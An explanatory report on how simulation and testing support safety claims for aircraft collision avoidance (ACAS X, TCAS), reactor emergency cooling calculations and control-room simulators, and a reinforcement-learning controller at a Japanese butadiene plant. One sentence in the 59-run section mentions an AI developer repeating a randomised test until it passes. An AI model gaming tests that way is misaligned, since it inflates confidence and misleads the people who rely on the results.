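The simulation is interactive only for aircraft with a collision avoidance system, which respond through their own software and simulated pilots. An aircraft without one keeps to its generated path whatever the other aircraft does, much as in a replay test.

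### Risk ratios and the pilot who doesn't respond

Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk. The probability with the system includes near mid-air collisions that the system causes.

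| Comparison | Published result | Assumption about pilots |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on one aircraft, against no system | Risk about 8 times lower, a ratio of about 0.125 | Not given with the figure |
| TCAS on both aircraft, against no system | Risk about 62 times lower, a ratio of about 0.016 | Both crews respond |
| ACAS Xa against TCAS II in European traffic | Safety benefit 16% to 24% greater | Crews respond |
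| ACAS Xa against TCAS II in European traffic | Safety benefit about 47% greater | One crew doesn't respond |

The first two rows come from Katz and colleagues, and the others come from EUROCONTROL. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, pilots who respond do so after five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g until they reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Real pilots vary more, and flight monitoring has found that some respond too slowly and others too aggressively.

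An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk ratio is 0.05 when pilots obey an advisory and 1 when they ignore it. If 80% obey, the overall ratio is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24

which is nearly five times the ratio for obedient pilots. Even flawless logic, with a ratio of zero whenever pilots obeyed, would bring the total down only to 0.20. Raising compliance to 90% with the original logic would bring it to 0.145.

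The example understates the risk in one respect, because a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises can be worse off than with no system. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while their TCAS was instructing them to climb. They descended. The crew of a cargo jet also descended, following their own TCAS, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Katz and colleagues count the fixed assumptions in TCAS among the factors. TCAS can reverse an advisory partway through, but it did not do so in time here. The later version 7.1 changed the reversal logic to deal better with a crew that isn't following its advisory. Under current procedures, pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

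EUROCONTROL's tests included encounters resembling Überlingen, as well as the runs in which one pilot did nothing. ACAS Xa's larger advantage when one pilot did nothing makes sense, because its table was built to allow for uncertain pilot responses. However, a pilot who ignores an advisory is easier to model than one who is following someone else's instructions.

EUROCONTROL also looked for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II, and found some. TCAS II was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa issued resolution advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL attributed the missing advisories to aircraft converging very slowly and found no harm to safety in simulation. It recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European operations, with monitoring in service.

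### Searching for likely failures

Most randomly sampled encounters end safely, so random sampling is a slow way to learn how a good system fails. Testers can sample dangerous encounters more often and give each less weight in the average, which keeps the estimated failure rate correct. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly, without estimating how often they occur.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), members of the ACAS X validation team applied the method to prototypes from the FAA. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences of choices and learns which ones earn a high score. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the set-up, in which the program chooses the seeds for the random-number generators that drive the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models. A run scores well only if it ends in a near mid-air collision,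 and among those runs the score is the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability. A near-collision that needs a slow pilot (say, one chance in ten) and a moderate altimeter error (one in twenty) therefore scores higher than one that needs a one-in-a-million gust.

The team searched for the most likely near-collisions between two aircraft and among three, and stress-tested ACAS X against TCAS to find where the two differed. They gave the results to the developers while the design could still change. ACAS Xa still caused a near-collision in EUROCONTROL's later simulations, during a "vertical chase" in which both aircraft were moving in the same vertical direction.

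The three-aircraft tests filled a gap that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had described in an earlier project report. The laboratory had found from radar archives that encounters among several aircraft were more frequent than expected, but nobody had used encounter models to analyse how TCAS handled them. Neither sampling nor stress testing guarantees that no failures remain, and we can infer little about the failure rate from a search that finds no failures unless we know how good the search was.

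### Flight trials and monitoring

Katz and colleagues describe two kinds of flight test for ACAS Xa. In two developmental campaigns, crews flew 279 scripted encounters. These were far too few to measure a risk ratio, but they exposed several performance problems, and engineers used the data to validate and correct the simulators. The FAA programme then flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. Those flights led to changes in the traffic advisories and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

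The tracking software most needs evidence from real flights. EUROCONTROL points out that simulations tested the advisory logic over the equivalent of billions of flight hours, while the evidence on tracking came from tens of thousands of hours, often in flight trials. Careful validation had missed two recent faults in new TCAS II equipment, which took more than a year to find and fix.

TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report every time they issue a resolution advisory. Regulators and researchers collect these reports to look for problems, and they have decades of them for TCAS. The rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Radar and air traffic control also improved over that time, so TCAS doesn't account for the whole decline.

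ACAS Xa has no comparable record. Its technical standard was completed in 2018, but according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), no airline was using it yet. One reason is that Europe did not approve it for its airspace until March 2025, when the rule proposed in EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) took effect. Until airlines fly with ACAS Xa, its advantage over TCAS II remains mostly a prediction from simulation.

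### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's TCAS II gave a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. It gave no resolution advisory because the system suppresses such advisories below about 900 feet during descent. The helicopter carried no TCAS.

The NTSB's investigation tested ACAS X in simulation. Lincoln Laboratory reconstructed the encounter and ran each combination of equipment at least 100 times with different sensor errors. The simulated pilots did nothing after a traffic advisory and obeyed a resolution advisory after five seconds.

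| Simulated equipment | Risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr (the draft helicopter version) on the helicopter, normal TCAS II on the jet | More than 50% lower |

ACAS Xa as now specified would have issued no resolution advisory either, because it has the same altitude limits as TCAS II. Those limits date from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground set off alerts in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limits. EUROCONTROL's simulated encounters began at 1,000 feet, so its 30 billion equivalent hours did not cover flight below that altitude.

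The reconstruction is good evidence that the altitude limits mattered in this accident, but weaker evidence about how much lowering them would help in general. It covers a single encounter, so it can't show how many unnecessary alerts lower limits would produce at other airports. It also assumes that pilots always obey the alerts, even close to the ground in the middle of a demanding approach. When the NTSB had two airline crews fly the same approach in a simulator with a traffic advisory, one crew rated the workload 7 out of 10, a level they considered intolerable. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, investigators nevertheless concluded that designers could lower the limits for ACAS Xa. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that the board recommended ACAS X for all aircraft that now carry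 TCAS and for helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports.

### Why modelling the other aircraft worked

Engineers had millions of hours of recorded traffic and had to predict only about a minute of flight at a time. Pilots can do only a few relevant things in that minute, and both crews want to avoid a collision.

The two computers also follow a shared protocol. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The second aircraft's software must then choose a compatible manoeuvre. TCAS and ACAS X both use this protocol, which has no equivalent for drivers and pedestrians, so a simulator can reproduce much of the other aircraft's response from a published standard.

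Some of these advantages disappear with new kinds of traffic. Small drones fly low, where conventional radar-based models represent traffic poorly, and *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) calls for new models of that airspace. Modellers have to rely on expert opinion for types of aircraft that hardly exist yet. Even a good model may not suit uses other than the one it was built for. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters designed to trigger collision avoidance may be unsuitable for testing a system meant to keep aircraft well apart.

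Coordination also gets harder when the manoeuvres include turns. With vertical manoeuvres, if one aircraft climbs, the other should descend. But two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it, and the best combination for crossing paths is less clear. The protocol would also help much less if an operator learned that other aircraft always give way and began to exploit this.

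Pilots can change how they respond to the system over months. EUROCONTROL notes that frequent false alerts may lead pilots to ignore advisories, including the ones that matter. In the invented example, if nuisance alerts cut compliance from 80% to 60%, the risk ratio rises from 0.24 to 0.43 with the same software. A simulation of one-minute encounters with a fixed pilot model would miss that change. It would also miss the opposite effect, which is quite plausible for ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS II, and crews may take alerts more seriously when they see fewer of them.

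## Reactor cooling calculations and control room simulators

No commercial power reactor has ever had one of its largest cooling pipes suddenly break, so nuclear engineers have no equivalent of the millions of hours of recorded traffic available for testing collision avoidance. Nobody will break a pipe at a working plant as a test, either. So when a plant's owner wants to run the reactor at higher power (a power uprate) or load a new kind of fuel, it has to show by calculation that the emergency cooling would still protect the fuel after such a break. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to accept the calculation.

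### What the calculation has to show

In a pressurised water reactor, water at high pressure carries heat away from the fuel, which sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, most of the water escapes within seconds, partly as steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the emergency system has to refill the reactor before the cladding gets too hot. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat and leaving the metal brittle.

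The limits are in a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.46, published online as eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*:

| Calculated quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | 17% of its original thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen produced | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
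| Shape of the core | Still coolable after any deformation |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low for as long as the decay heat requires |

The owner has to run the calculation for a range of pipe breaks in different places, up to the largest pipe breaking completely so that water pours from both ends. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), regulators developed the limits on temperature and oxidation as surrogates for keeping the core in a shape that water can cool.

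### From pessimistic assumptions to best estimates

When the rule took effect in 1974, owners had to use the pessimistic assumptions in its Appendix K. One was that decay heat would be 1.2 times the standard value. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) cites an early study that replaced five such assumptions with realistic ones, which lowered the calculated peak temperature while the core was refilling by about 700°F (390°C).

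The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157, 1989) acknowledges that the old method's pessimism restricted how some plants could operate and diverted effort into analyses whose assumptions were known to be unphysical. In 1988, the NRC began to allow an alternative, now usually called best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis. The owner calculates what would realistically happen, estimates how wrong the calculation could be, and shows "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. Owners may still use Appendix K instead.

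The NRC accepts 95% as a high probability, mainly because engineers already used that figure for similar questions about heat and flow. The remaining 5% applies only if the pipe breaks, which is very unlikely, so the NRC is not accepting a one-in-twenty chance of an accident. Cladding that passes 2,200°F has also not necessarily melted.

The method compares one calculated temperature with one limit, so it does not produce a probability of failure. *Quantifying Safety Margin Using the Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC)* describes an approach from Idaho National Laboratory that aims to produce one by comparing the whole range of possible loads with the range of strengths. Little research has examined the statistical significance of its results.

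### The accepted method, step by step

Boyack and colleagues, a team from the NRC, national laboratories, industry and universities, developed the code scaling, applicability and uncertainty method to support the 1988 change. "Code" here means the simulation program. They demonstrated the method on a large break in a four-loop Westinghouse reactor, using the program TRAC. The method has 14 steps in five main stages.

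**Analysts define the scenario.** The results apply only to one type of accident in one type of plant, because different physical processes matter in different accidents. Boyack and colleagues chose a break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor.

Dozens of physical processes occur during the accident, too many to study closely, so experts rank them by their effect on the safety limits. The top group here included the flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and bypass, in which emergency water escapes through the break without reaching the core. The ranking relies on judgement, and if the experts overlook a process or rank it too low, analysts will probably not examine it in later stages.

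The engineers choose a program and freeze one version of it, so nobody can change it after the evaluation and keep the old conclusions. They then compare its equations with the ranked list to check that the program is adequate. TRAC, for example, had no model for nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water, so the team had to work out separately how much difference the nitrogen could make.

Engineers validate the program against two kinds of experiments. Separate-effects tests reproduce one process, sometimes at full size. Integral tests reproduce a whole accident in a smaller facility, such as the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, which had a small nuclear core. The program divides the plant into cells, and engineers must divide the test facilities the same way, so they can't improve the match by choosing a special grid for each test. The NRC also expects them to check quantities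 besides cladding temperature, because two errors can cancel and still give the right temperature.

Boyack and colleagues varied seven uncertain quantities, such as the fuel's conductivity and the behaviour of the pumps. They approximated TRAC's results with simple formulas fitted to 184 calculated temperatures, then sampled the formulas 50,000 times. This gave a 95% value of 1,447°F to compare with the limit, reached early in the accident while the water was escaping.

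They then added corrections for effects that the sampling had left out. With those included, the highest 95% value came later, during refilling:

| Late temperature peak | °F |
|---|---|
| 95% value from the sampling | 1,336 |
| Hottest fuel channel, simplified to save computing | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | +18 |
| Error in how TRAC implemented a heat-transfer formula | +160 |
| Steam obstructing the refilling, at full size | +106 |
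| Emergency water bypassing the core, at full size | −34 |
| **Total** | **1,572** |

The total is 628°F below the limit, a margin an owner can use for an uprate or a longer fuel cycle. The largest correction was for an error in the program, a verification failure that no amount of sampling inside TRAC would have revealed. That correction also helped move the worst moment of the accident from the first peak to the last.

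The NRC later issued a broader guide to developing and checking such models, Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*. The NRC (2006) announced it together with a matching review plan for its own staff. The older guide stayed in use, although the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2013) found that it lacked newer data.

### Why a small rig can mislead

Nearly all integral tests use facilities much smaller than a power reactor, and engineers can't shrink every property of a reactor by the same factor. If they build a vertical water channel at its full height but with a hundredth of the volume, its diameter must be a tenth of the original. Each litre of water then has ten times as much wall area around it, so the metal walls heat the water far more than they would in the real plant. Shortening the channel reduces this effect but changes how gravity drives the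 water. A report by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD/NEA, 2016) lists eight methods for scaling the behaviour of a whole system.

Bypass shows what can go wrong. Emergency water has to run down a ring-shaped gap around the core while steam rushes up it towards the break. Researchers had measured how much water got through in models at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths and one-fifth scale, and in one full-size rig. Compared with these tests, TRAC overestimated how much water reached the bottom of the reactor at small scale, an optimistic error, and underestimated it at full size. An analyst with only the small models would probably have added a penalty to the temperature, whereas the full-size data supported a reduction of 34°F.

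Engineers therefore run the same program, with the same settings, against tests at several scales and look at how the error changes with scale. Where they can, they test individual processes at full size. If the trend suggests that the program is optimistic for a real reactor, the NRC expects the owner to improve it. The NRC won't accept an optimistic program that can't account for the effects of scale.

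Boyack and colleagues treated results from LOFT and similar facilities only as supporting evidence. These tests increased confidence that the program included the main processes, but a known error at small scale doesn't transfer directly to a full plant. Most integral tests also use electrically heated rods, so they provide little evidence about decay heat or the reaction between cladding and steam. The owner has to estimate the uncertainties in both from other experiments.

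A similar problem arises when a company uses a demonstration reactor as evidence for a commercial one. A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 allows applicants to rely on data from demonstration programmes run by the US energy and war departments. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Developers of autonomous systems could usefully list the safety-relevant differences between their test environments and the places where the systems will be used.

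### The 59-run rule

Fitting formulas to a program's results becomes laborious as the number of uncertain inputs grows. Many analysts now use a simpler method, based on a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks. They simulate the accident 59 times, drawing a new random value for every uncertain input each time, and compare the highest temperature from all the runs with the limit.

Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. One random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 59 do so is

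0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So there is a 95.2% chance that at least one run reaches T or higher, in which case the highest run does too. If that highest run is under 2,200°F, the owner can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs are under 2,200°F. With 58 runs, the chance that all fall below T is 0.051, slightly too high, so 59 is the minimum. (This is the equation behind the 3/n rule, with the failure rate fixed at 5% and solved for n.)

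The number of runs needed depends on how many results the owner wants to bound together. Shockling (2015), in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, gives 93 runs as the minimum for a joint claim about temperature and oxidation. The number of uncertain inputs doesn't affect this minimum, because every run varies all of them at once.

Shockling, who worked for the reactor maker Westinghouse, also tested how the rule performs. He treated about 2,700 calculated accidents from real plant analyses as the full population, so he knew that the true 95th percentile was 1,771°F. He then simulated 10,000 analyses at each of several sample sizes. With larger samples, the analyst can use the third or fifth highest run and keep the same confidence.

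| Runs in each analysis | Run used as the result | Average excess over the true value | Standard deviation of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 150°F | 101°F |
| 124 | Third highest | 88°F | 62°F |
| 181 | Fifth highest | 68°F | 46°F |

About 5% of the analyses came out too low at every sample size, as the theory predicts, but with more runs they were too low by a smaller amount. The regulator and the owner both have a reason to prefer more runs, because the regulator wants to avoid a serious underestimate and the owner wants to avoid a needlessly high result.

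An owner who dislikes the first result can't draw another 59 runs and report the lower of the two results. The chance that both results reach T is 0.952 × 0.952, or about 0.91, so the confidence drops from 95% to 91%. The same problem arises when an AI developer repeats a randomised test until it passes.

### What the rule assumes

The guarantee covers only the population of runs the analyst has defined. In Shockling's example, a claim about accidents in January must use January temperatures as inputs, not temperatures from the whole year. The input ranges and probabilities must also be right, and the analyst has to choose which inputs to vary. A plant model can have up to about 100,000 inputs. According to *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU* (2011), analysts in practice vary several tens.

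The guarantee also applies to what the program would predict, which may differ from what a reactor would do. Shockling examined the effect of such differences by adding errors to his imitation analyses. Random errors with a standard deviation of 80°F spread the results out and raised the highest ones, so the confidence with 59 runs rose to 96.9%. The confidence also rose when the program always predicted temperatures too high.

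An error in the other direction is more dangerous. On average, the highest of 59 runs was 150°F above the true value. Results that were 150°F too low would cancel that allowance, and the implementation error that Boyack and colleagues found in TRAC amounted to 160°F at one stage of the accident. Running the faulty program 181 times would be worse, because the larger sample leaves an average allowance of only 68°F. More runs help with uncertainty that the analyst has put into the simulation, but errors in the program have to be found by other means, such as experiments and code checks.

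The limits can be wrong too. After research identified further ways for cladding to become brittle in this kind of accident, the NRC proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). In *Draft Final Rule*, McCree (2016), the agency's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to approve a final version. In July 2026, the text in eCFR still had the old limits and listed its latest amendment as 2007.

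This matters most for new fuel, which US companies want to enrich more and leave in the reactor for longer. The *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* warns that heavily used fuel may break into fragments during the accident, move within the cladding and spill out of it. A calculation could show the cladding staying below 2,200°F and still leave out this process, so meeting that old limit may no longer guarantee that the core can be cooled.

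### Control rooms and their crews

Small breaks are more likely than large ones and usually develop more slowly. In these accidents, the NRC considers calculation errors much less important than whether operators recognise what is happening and whether the right equipment is available and correctly used. Better calculations still help, because engineers rely on them when they write the operators' instructions.

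Operators train and take their licensing tests on simulators. Another federal rule, 10 CFR 55.46, requires a plant-referenced simulator, which represents one particular plant's control room, to respond to operators and to normal and accident conditions as engineers expect that plant to respond. The owner must keep testing the simulator and correct the discrepancies. If trainees use it to gain the required experience of changing reactor power, its core model must match the plant's most recent fuel load. That makes it something like a digital twin, although engineers update it with each refuelling instead of continuously.

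An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, sets out how to test control room simulators. Engineers prefer to compare a simulator with measurements from the plant, but they have none for a severe accident, so they rely on engineering analysis or expert judgement instead. A crew training for such an accident in a realistic control room may therefore be seeing the output of a model that engineers have checked mainly against another model.

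The simulators also help test changes to the control room, such as replacing dials with screens. The NRC's guidance for reviewing such changes, NUREG-0711, includes integrated system validation, which tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. Working crews go through normal operations, equipment failures and accidents on a simulator that closely matches the finished design. Observers record whether the crews keep the plant within its limits and carry out the essential tasks in time. They also look at workload and how well the crews understand the state of the plant. The owner sets the standard for passing beforehand and must deal with the problems found.

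A full control room simulator can start with a fault and generate the alarms that follow from it, provided the engineers have modelled the connections between them. This is much closer to real operation than Boeing's original MCAS test, which left out the alarms.

The small number of crews is a serious limitation. Suppose six crews face the same failure and all handle it correctly. Even if they are a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. A claim as strong as the one for cladding temperature would require 59 crews without a failure, far more than one plant employs. Running more scenarios with the same six crews adds information about the design but doesn't increase the number of crews sampled. The crews probably also expect something to go wrong, as in the tests of the redesigned 737 MAX.

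Integrated system validation is better at finding faults in a design than at measuring how often crews will make mistakes. A confusing display can show up with the first or second crew, but a mistake that one crew in fifty would make will probably not appear.

### Changing a model after approval

Owners keep correcting and improving their cooling calculations after the NRC has accepted them. Under 10 CFR 50.46, they must estimate how every change or newly discovered error affects the calculated peak temperature and report it at least once a year. If the effect exceeds 50°F (28°C), they must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Owners must add the sizes of these effects together, regardless of direction, so substantial changes to a model trigger the 30-day report even if they leave the calculated temperature the same. For example, corrections of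 +30°F and −30°F count as 60°F.

A digital twin is harder to fit into this system because the method Boyack and colleagues developed depends on a frozen program. An AI model that retrains on plant data raises the same difficulty. One workable option is to let the twin update for maintenance and monitoring but use a frozen copy for safety calculations. Another is to approve the updating procedure and limit how far the results may move before the validation must be repeated.

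A proposal from July 2026 goes some way towards the second arrangement, though it isn't specifically about digital twins or AI. According to Power Magazine, it is part of a package of 17 changes to reactor licensing that the NRC drew up in response to a presidential order. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* explains that owners with an acceptable programme for verification, validation and measuring uncertainty could make some changes to their analysis methods without the prior NRC review now required.

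The proposal would shift some of the NRC's attention from individual changes to the owner's process for checking them. Owners should correct a model promptly when new experiments contradict it, and the proposal could make that easier. But the NRC might not see a mistaken change until after the owner had used it. The quality of the owner's checks would matter a great deal, because a single fault can have a large effect. In the TRAC error, a fault in one heat-transfer formula moved the calculated temperature by more than three times the amount that now requires a report within 30 days.

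## An AI controller for a distillation column

The automation company Yokogawa and the owner of a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, trained an AI controller on a simulated distillation column. After several checks, they let it operate two valves on the real column. It ran for 35 days in early 2022, and the owner adopted it permanently in March 2023.

Almost all the public information about the project comes from the two companies, mainly from Yokogawa, which sells the controller.

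### The column and the reported results

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. This one purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level to protect product quality. They also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Sudden rain or snow could make doing both difficult.

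Conventional controllers already ran much of the process. The most common kind, a PID controller, adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, how that error has built up and how fast it is changing. More advanced controllers use a mathematical model to choose the targets. Neither kind worked for this task, so operators adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The report, which Yokogawa sponsored, covers a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner.

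The new controller uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that ACAS X's testers used to search for near-collisions. Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Yokogawa had already tried the algorithm on a simulated chemical plant and on a training rig with three connected water tanks.

Yokogawa (2022) announced the first results jointly with JSR, which then owned the plant. The controller had run for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February, with basically no human intervention and no substandard product. JSR sold the business that April, and it became ENEOS Materials. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's permanent adoption and reported that it had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual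 control. That figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller.

Press coverage provides little independent confirmation. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* attributes the results to the companies, and Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) is an interview with a Yokogawa vice president, Hiroshi Tanoguchi. The best outside evidence for the main claim is that the owner has kept using the controller. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. A manufacturer is unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoils its product, but continued use is better evidence that the controller is useful than that it is safe.

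### From the simulator to the real valves

Engineers built a model of the column from the plant's design information, and the program learned by trying valve settings in it. The result depends on the model, as it does with ACAS X, whose designers calculated the best policy for a model of air traffic. A program that searches for high scores will find settings that work well in the simulator, including any that work only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulated column loses heat too slowly in the rain. The program may learn to keep too little steam in reserve, and no test on the same simulator will reveal the mistake. The companies' accounts give no figures for how closely the simulated column matched the real one, so outsiders can't judge how large this risk was.

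The next check used a year of measurements from the real equipment, not the simulator data used for training, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government collection that includes this project. Engineers checked whether the controller's output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training, Control Global reports.

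This was a replay test, so it could expose an absurd or erratic instruction but couldn't show how the column would have responded to the controller. Suppose the recorded level is rising and an operator opens a valve that the controller would have left shut. The next reading the controller receives shows the level falling because of the operator's action, so the test can't show whether the level would have kept rising with the valve shut.

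For the next six months, the controller made recommendations from live data, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This was the first time the real column responded to the controller's choices, so this stage could reveal errors in the simulator that the replay could not. The companies seem to have chosen this gradual handover themselves, whereas financial rules require trading firms to limit a new algorithm's exposure.

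The evidence was still selective, because operators never tried the recommendations they rejected. If operators accept 95 of 100 recommendations and all 95 work, nobody learns what the other five would have done. Those five are probably the riskiest, though some may have been good. Plant staff told Yokogawa that the controller sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of, and that a person can't operate both valves at once. Six months of hand-entered settings therefore didn't fully test how the controller would behave when it could move both valves itself.

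The 35-day trial did test this. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. Sakura said there was no manual takeover during the trial. The calls are consistent with that, but they show that some operators were uneasy about what they saw.

### How much the running time proves

Applied to hours of running, the 3/n rule gives the following bounds, assuming a constant failure rate.

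| Time without a failure | Hours | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 35-day trial | 840 | One in 280 hours (12 days) |
| One year | 8,760 | One in 2,920 hours (4 months) |
| Four years | 35,040 | One in 11,680 hours (16 months) |

The figures in the last two rows are generous because they don't account for maintenance shutdowns. The 35-day trial took place entirely in winter, so it provided no evidence about how the controller performs in summer weather. One member of the production team put the controller's reliability at 100%, which is far more than four years of operation can establish.

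The table also depends on the controller having stayed the same, and Yokogawa's accounts of this are hard to reconcile. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown, but the customer story describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may both be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old model could have continued but the engineers chose to improve it. Either way, the 35-day record belongs to the earlier version. The plant's staff were also working on another model, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They sensibly planned to return to the current model if the new one failed, but each new version still starts with no operating record.

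In these accounts, success means good product and no takeover by an operator. An accident at a chemical plant should be much rarer than a bad batch, so it would take far longer to show from clean running alone that the controller won't cause one. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, an owner may not assume that a control system not built to the standard fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating even that rate with the 3/n rule would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

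### Protections that don't depend on the simulator

The companies didn't need to prove such a low rate, because the controller was, in Sakura's words, "never the only safety barrier". The first of the other barriers is a set of fixed rules that keep the controller's outputs within the equipment's safe operating range. If training has produced a bad habit, these rules limit how far the controller can act on it. They may not prevent two valve settings that are each acceptable alone from causing trouble together.

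Operators can also stop the AI and return to conventional control, which for this column presumably means adjusting the valves by hand again. That may become harder as operators lose practice, since Tanoguchi said they no longer needed to do anything for this task. A takeover also works only if somebody notices the problem in time.

The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment also remained in place. An interlock blocks an action, or forces a safe one, when a measurement crosses a set limit. Engineers can test a shutdown on the real plant by feeding in a false high-level signal and checking that the right valve closes. The test is equally valid whatever might cause the level to rise, including a badly trained controller, a tired operator or a stuck pump.

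An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose the controller pushes the column towards a dangerous state once every two years, and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100. The expected accident rate is

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per year

or one in 200 years. If the simulator was badly wrong and the controller causes ten times as many dangerous situations, the rate rises to one accident in 20 years. That is probably unacceptable, but without the shutdown system it would be five accidents a year. The simulated tests now have to support only a modest claim, that the controller won't call on the shutdown system too often.

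The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the controller and the shutdown system read the same level sensor and it sticks, the controller may overfill the column without the shutdown system detecting it. MCAS had a similar weakness, because one false reading could both activate it and confuse the crew. The shutdown system must also cover the hazard being assessed. Interlocks on level and pressure won't prevent a slow loss of product quality, so evidence that the controller maintains quality must still come from the simulator, the operators' review and laboratory tests of the product.

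None of these barriers directly alerts operators when the plant enters conditions the controller never trained on, and the published requirements for the Yokogawa controller don't include such a warning. In another project in the ministries' collection, by the refiner ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the system must indicate when the plant is outside the range of its training, and the developers must limit how often it wrongly reports that conditions are familiar. This warning can't measure in advance what share of conditions the training didn't cover.

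### Rules for changing a hazardous process

A shutdown system protects only against hazards that somebody has identified, so safety rules require owners to look for new hazards before they change a plant. The US workplace safety rule 29 CFR 1910.119 generally covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of a flammable gas such as butadiene. It doesn't apply in Japan, but an American owner would have to follow a written management-of-change procedure before changing the technology, equipment or procedures. The procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The owner would also have to train the affected workers before start-up.

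If the change is significant enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup safety review. Reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place and training is complete. The requirements for managing change and for this review don't mention simulation. An employer could include simulated results in the technical basis for the change, but the rule sets no standard for the simulator.

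The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. The case for exempting a retrained controller is weak, even if its inputs, outputs and limits stay the same, because engineers retrain a controller to change how it operates the valves.

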